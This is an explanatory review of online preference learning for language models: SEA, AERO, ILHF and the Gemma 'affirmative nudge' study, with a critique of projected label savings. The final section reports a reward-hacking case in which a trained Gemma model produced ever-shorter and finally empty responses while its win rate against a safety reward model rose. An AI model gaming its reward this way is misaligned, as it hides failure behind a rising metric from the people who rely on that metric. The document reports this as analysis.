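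This would take little extra work to check, because Melikidze and colleagues have already computed a judge score for every candidate response. They could train one ensemble on double Thompson sampling's pairs and another on random pairs, have each pick the best of the 30 responses to each new prompt, and compare the judge's scores for their picks. If the ensemble that chose its own pairs did better, double Thompson sampling would still be a good way to train that ensemble, even though those pairs make poor training data for other models.

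## Updating the language model while labels are collected

In both the Gemini Nano experiment and ActiveUltraFeedback, the models that wrote the candidate responses did not change while labels were collected, so the selection method could only choose among responses those models would have written anyway.

Suppose the rewards of a language model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses is about 1.8 above the average. If training raises the average to that level and the spread stays the same, the best of the next 16 is about 3.5 above the original average. The untrained model would need to generate about 3,000 responses to produce one that good.

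If the language model is updated while labels are being collected, raters judge its latest responses, and their labels can correct the reward model where it is going wrong. In offline training, the developer collects all the labels before training the language model. Training then moves the language model toward responses unlike those the raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Liu and colleagues identify this as a weakness of ordinary RLHF.

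### Sampling a whole language model

An early proposal put the uncertainty in the language model itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, did without a separate reward model and used the log-probability of a response as its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = π(y) / (π(y) + π(y′))

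where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes y. Fitting this formula to raters' choices trains the language model directly. If raters choose y twice as often as y′, the model learns to write y twice as often. Ordinary RLHF would push it toward always writing y, which is why Xu and colleagues call their method inclusive learning from human feedback, or ILHF.

Ensemble-ILHF keeps several language models. For each prompt it picks one at random, and that model writes both responses. This is Thompson sampling with a single draw per prompt, so a rater never compares responses from different models. Double Thompson sampling makes two draws, so such comparisons can occur.

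Xu and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language with two tokens, using small recurrent networks and 100 rounds of 64 prompts each. The ensemble approached the target distribution of responses significantly faster than a single ILHF model did. The ensemble would be hard to scale up. The largest one they describe has 50 models, and 50 copies of a 9-billion-parameter model would have 450 billion parameters. Later systems train one language model and represent uncertainty with small reward heads.

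### How SEA trains both models

Liu and colleagues built such a system, called SEA, for sample-efficient alignment. For paid labelling, it works as follows.

1. The current language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the Thompson-then-variance rule pairs a likely winner with an uncertain opponent, using an ensemble of 20 heads.
3. A rater labels about 70% of the pairs. For each of the others, the system draws one head at random and uses its preference as the label.
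4. The heads train on rater labels only, in five batches drawn from all those collected so far.
5. The language model trains on the new pairs, including those that the heads labelled, and then writes the next candidates.

Raters label every sample during a warm-up of about 1,000 samples. Because of the rule in step 2, SEA's main results do not show how double Thompson sampling performs.

Liu and colleagues use labels from the heads because they require no human raters and help keep the candidates varied. Suppose 12 of the 20 heads score short summaries higher and 8 score long ones higher. If the labels came from the ensemble's average, they would all favour short summaries, and the language model might soon stop writing long ones. The 8 heads would then have no long summaries to select, and raters could not test whether those heads were right. When each label comes from a single head, about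 40% of the labels favour long summaries.

This probably slows the loss of variety more than it prevents it. DPO has a setting β that controls how far the trained model moves from its starting point. If a share p of labels favours one response, DPO's loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of that response over the other by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

SEA uses a β of 0.1, so labels that favor short summaries 60 to 40 would multiply the odds of writing a short one by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that began by writing both kinds equally often would end up writing short ones 98% of the time. Training takes small steps and may never get that far, but the model's responses don't keep the 60 to 40 split in the labels.

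### What each part of SEA adds

Liu and colleagues tested the components of SEA separately on a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. The simplest version updated the language model after every batch but sent raters two random samples from it. Choosing pairs with the ensemble gave better results, and adding labels from single heads improved them again. The versions ranked in the same order when the system also used its reward model to pick the best of several responses at test time. Results stopped improving early when the language model was kept fixed.

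No version combined random pairs with labels from the heads. The ablation therefore can't show whether those labels help by keeping the candidates varied or by giving the language model more data.

The main experiment used Reddit posts from TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and a budget of 50,000 labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia language models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method of learning from comparisons. SEA beat both offline training and random pairs from the current model in all nine combinations of model size and training method. With DPO, random pairs took two to five times as many labels as SEA to reach the same win rates.

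The labels that come from a head instead of a rater can account for some of that saving. When raters label 70% of the pairs, the language model trains on 1.43 pairs for every rater label. If a head's label were as useful as a rater's, this would give a 1.4-fold saving even if the way pairs are selected had no effect. That is a large part of a twofold saving but a small part of a fivefold one.

Liu and colleagues also tested two other active methods with DPO. XPO adds a bonus to the loss that encourages the language model to try unusual responses. Active preference learning (APL), the selection method that Oh and colleagues tested, has no ensemble. With APL, the model learned much faster than with random pairs at 1 billion parameters but about equally fast at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small improvement at the smallest size and fell short at the larger ones. Only SEA had an advantage at every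 size.

For the 1-billion-parameter model, they then replaced the rater with GPT-4o-mini, prompted to pick the better summary. This rater was less consistent, and the learning curves became noisier. SEA again learned fastest and finished highest. APL led random pairs early but later fell behind them, while XPO finished ahead of them. The results for APL and XPO changed so much with the new rater that a single simulated rater seems a poor basis for ranking methods with close results.

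### SEA on other models and tasks

Singhal and colleagues later ran SEA on general requests instead of summaries and compared it with their own system, AERO, which sends raters only the prompts on which the heads disagree most. They used UltraFeedback prompts and three newer language models. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted percentage of requests on which GPT-4 Turbo prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. The number of rater labels is in brackets.

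| Language model | Before training | Random pairs from the current model | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

SEA beat random pairs on all three models with 29% fewer labels. In the intermediate results for the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA scored 40.6 after 9,300 labels, about what random pairs achieved with 38,400, so it needed roughly a quarter as many. On the Qwen model, SEA passed the final score of random pairs between 9,300 and 27,300 labels, which reduced the labels needed by a factor of at least 2.3. These estimates rest largely on single runs, but they fall in the range that Liu and colleagues reported, and GPT-4 Turbo had no part in the training.

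The results were less encouraging on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter models were hard to tell apart, and the untrained model ranked above two of the trained ones.

Singhal and colleagues also compared the heads' labels with the rater's. AERO uses the heads' labels only where the heads largely agree, but just 76.4% of 6,381 such labels matched the rater's. The rater's choices had no noise, so the heads evidently shared many errors. SEA's labels are probably even less accurate, because each comes from a single head and SEA chose the pairs for their uncertainty.

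When Singhal and colleagues used single heads to label AERO's pairs, as SEA does, the language model learned about equally fast at first and slightly more slowly from around the middle of training. This is some evidence against the argument for single-head labels. But AERO had already reserved the prompts with the most disagreement for raters, so there was less variety for single-head labels to preserve.

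The heads did not collapse into agreement during these runs. The average vote entropy was 0.44 early in training, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 at the end, where zero would mean unanimous votes. With a fixed language model, this entropy should fall as labels accumulate. Here the language model kept producing new kinds of response, on which the heads may have disagreed. Near-copies among the candidates may also have split the vote.

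Generating 20 candidates instead of 2 takes more compute. Over three runs with the smallest model, SEA took about 170 GPU-hours and 135,900 labels, while choosing pairs at random took 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. A developer who pays people for labels would accept another hundred GPU-hours to avoid 56,000 comparisons.

### A larger test with Gemma

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the rater. They measured the final win rate on another 1,000 prompts, with Gemma generating one response to each by always taking the most probable token. The win rate therefore measures the language model without best-of-N selection.

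They compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Model that writes responses for the rater | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original Gemma | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A newly trained Gemma after every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | The current Gemma, updated after every 64 labels | Two of 16 candidates at random |
| Online with uncertainty | The current Gemma, updated after every 64 labels | The pair of 16 candidates that varies most across 100 ensemble members |

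The last procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The periodic and online procedures also beat offline training, but by much less.

In this system, the rater's choices train only the reward model, which then supplies the training signal for Gemma. For every prompt with a label, Gemma trains on the pair the rater saw and on the pair made up of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains on two pairs from a prompt that no rater saw, each matching a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Gemma therefore trains on four pairs per label, compared with 1.43 in SEA. Asghari and colleagues also tried training Gemma directly on the rater's choices, without a reward model. The best version did better than offline training but much worse than the online procedure.

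### Keeping the language model from collapsing

In online training, the win rate climbs for a while and then falls sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. A developer can go back to a version of the model from before the fall, or lower the learning rate to postpone it, but both gave worse results than Asghari and colleagues' solution, the affirmative nudge.

Training raises or lowers the log-probability of a response y in proportion to a signal. With the nudge, the signal is

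P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number. Each pair appears in both orders. If the reward model gives y a 90% chance of winning, then without the nudge y gets a signal of 0.4 and y′ gets −0.4. An ε of 0.05 would change these to 0.45 and −0.35, and two equally good responses would both get 0.05 instead of zero.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change has such a large effect. If the responses were exact random samples from the language model, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average, because the pushes toward different responses would cancel. But each token in the candidates comes from the five most probable at that step, so on average the constant raises the combined probability of those five tokens and lowers that of all the others. This may well stop the gradual drift toward improbable tokens that repeated negative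 signals can cause.

### How much of the gain is due to selection

The tenfold saving comes from a comparison of two complete systems. The offline procedure lacks the nudge, and it trains Gemma on random pairs of responses, whereas the online procedures use the best and worst of 16. Some of the saving could therefore come from making better use of the reward model when training the language model.

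We can learn little from the periodic procedure about savings at 20,000 labels. It does not replace the model that generates the responses until it has collected 25,600 labels, so up to that point it collects the same data as the offline procedure.

The gap between the two online procedures is good evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty helped a language model that was already learning online. Both procedures use the nudge and update Gemma after every 64 labels. The version with uncertainty also has a larger reward head, but that didn't help the other procedures. The paper doesn't report this gap as a label saving, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be credited to selection alone.

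The Gemma system uses the maximum-variance rule, and Asghari and colleagues report no test of double Thompson sampling, so their results are also not evidence for it. Several of them had worked on the 2024 experiment, in which the maximum-variance rule fell far behind, and they don't say why they switched to it.

A plausible reason is that an improving language model already supplies good candidates. The maximum-variance rule probably fell behind in 2024 because it kept choosing strange responses from a fixed Gemini Nano. Once training has made poor responses rare, the rule can select the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about with less risk of choosing poor responses. The smaller candidate sets may also help. This is an inference, and running both rules in the same system would test it.

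Double Thompson sampling might do better in that test than it did in ActiveUltraFeedback, where DPO trained the language model only on the selected pairs. Those pairs often contained two strong responses, which gave the model little to learn from. The Gemma system also trains on pairs with a wide gap in reward, regardless of which pairs the rater compares.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs did as well as APL in their experiments because the current model's responses were already informative, in which case selection might be unnecessary. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, random pairs did better than APL on all three small models they trained, by 0.855 to 0.785 on Llama, 0.851 to 0.664 on Qwen and 0.685 to 0.651 on Gemma. But APL was the only selection method they tested, and its advantage had also disappeared in Liu and colleagues' largest model, where ensemble-based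 selection kept its advantage. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the case against selection applies mainly to methods that use a single estimate of the reward.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to reach 1,000-fold, with a million labels in their system matching a billion in offline training. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each procedure's win rates and extending it:

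w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which w passes 0.5, and b sets how quickly the loss rate, 1 − w, shrinks. Doubling the number of labels multiplies 1 − w by 2^(−b).

Write a₁ and b₁ for the system with uncertainty and a₂ and b₂ for offline training. The two have equal win rates when

(n₁/a₁)^(−b₁) = (n₂/a₂)^(−b₂)

Solving for n₂ and dividing by n₁ gives the label saving:

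n₂/n₁ = constant × n₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

The saving therefore grows as a power of the number of labels, with exponent b₁/b₂ − 1. For the saving to rise from tenfold to a thousandfold as n₁ goes from 20,000 labels to a million, it must grow by a factor of 100 while n₁ grows by a factor of 50. This requires a ratio b₁/b₂ of about 2.18, since 50 to the power 1.18 is about 100.

Small errors in the ratio have large effects.

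| b₁/b₂ | Projected saving at a million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

Asghari and colleagues give no margin of error for the fitted exponents. The offline exponent is more worrying because the data stop at 200,000 labels and the projection extends the curve to a billion, 5,000 times as many.

The fitted curve also assumes that the win rate approaches 1, where the rater always prefers the trained model's response. Some prompts make this impossible. If the original Gemma correctly answers "Positive" to a question about sentiment, a perfect model can only tie, and the rater's probability of preferring it stays near 0.5. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, no model could exceed a win rate of 0.95. The fitted curves would eventually pass that ceiling, and label savings calculated above it would be meaningless because neither system could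 reach those win rates.

*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the Gemma work, likewise accepts the improvement measured in simulation but urges caution about the thousandfold figure, which nobody has measured. A developer might also question the baseline, since few would collect a billion comparisons of responses from a model they had never updated. Anthropic was already updating its models about once a week in 2022, and the saving over a schedule like that would be smaller.

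No other team appears to have repeated the Gemma experiment. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce it.

### A rising win rate from a failing model

Extending the curve to a million labels also assumes that a higher win rate still means better responses. A language model that trains for long enough against one simulated rater may find responses that score well without being better. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a safety-focused reward model as the rater. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 responses they sampled were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 0.50 to above 0.70.

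With a fixed language model, best-of-N selection can exploit the rater's mistakes only through the candidates the model generates, but training the model removes that limit. Oh and colleagues caught the failure by reading the responses and running seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning alongside the win rate. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, judged by the same simulated rater that supplied the training labels, and a few sample responses.
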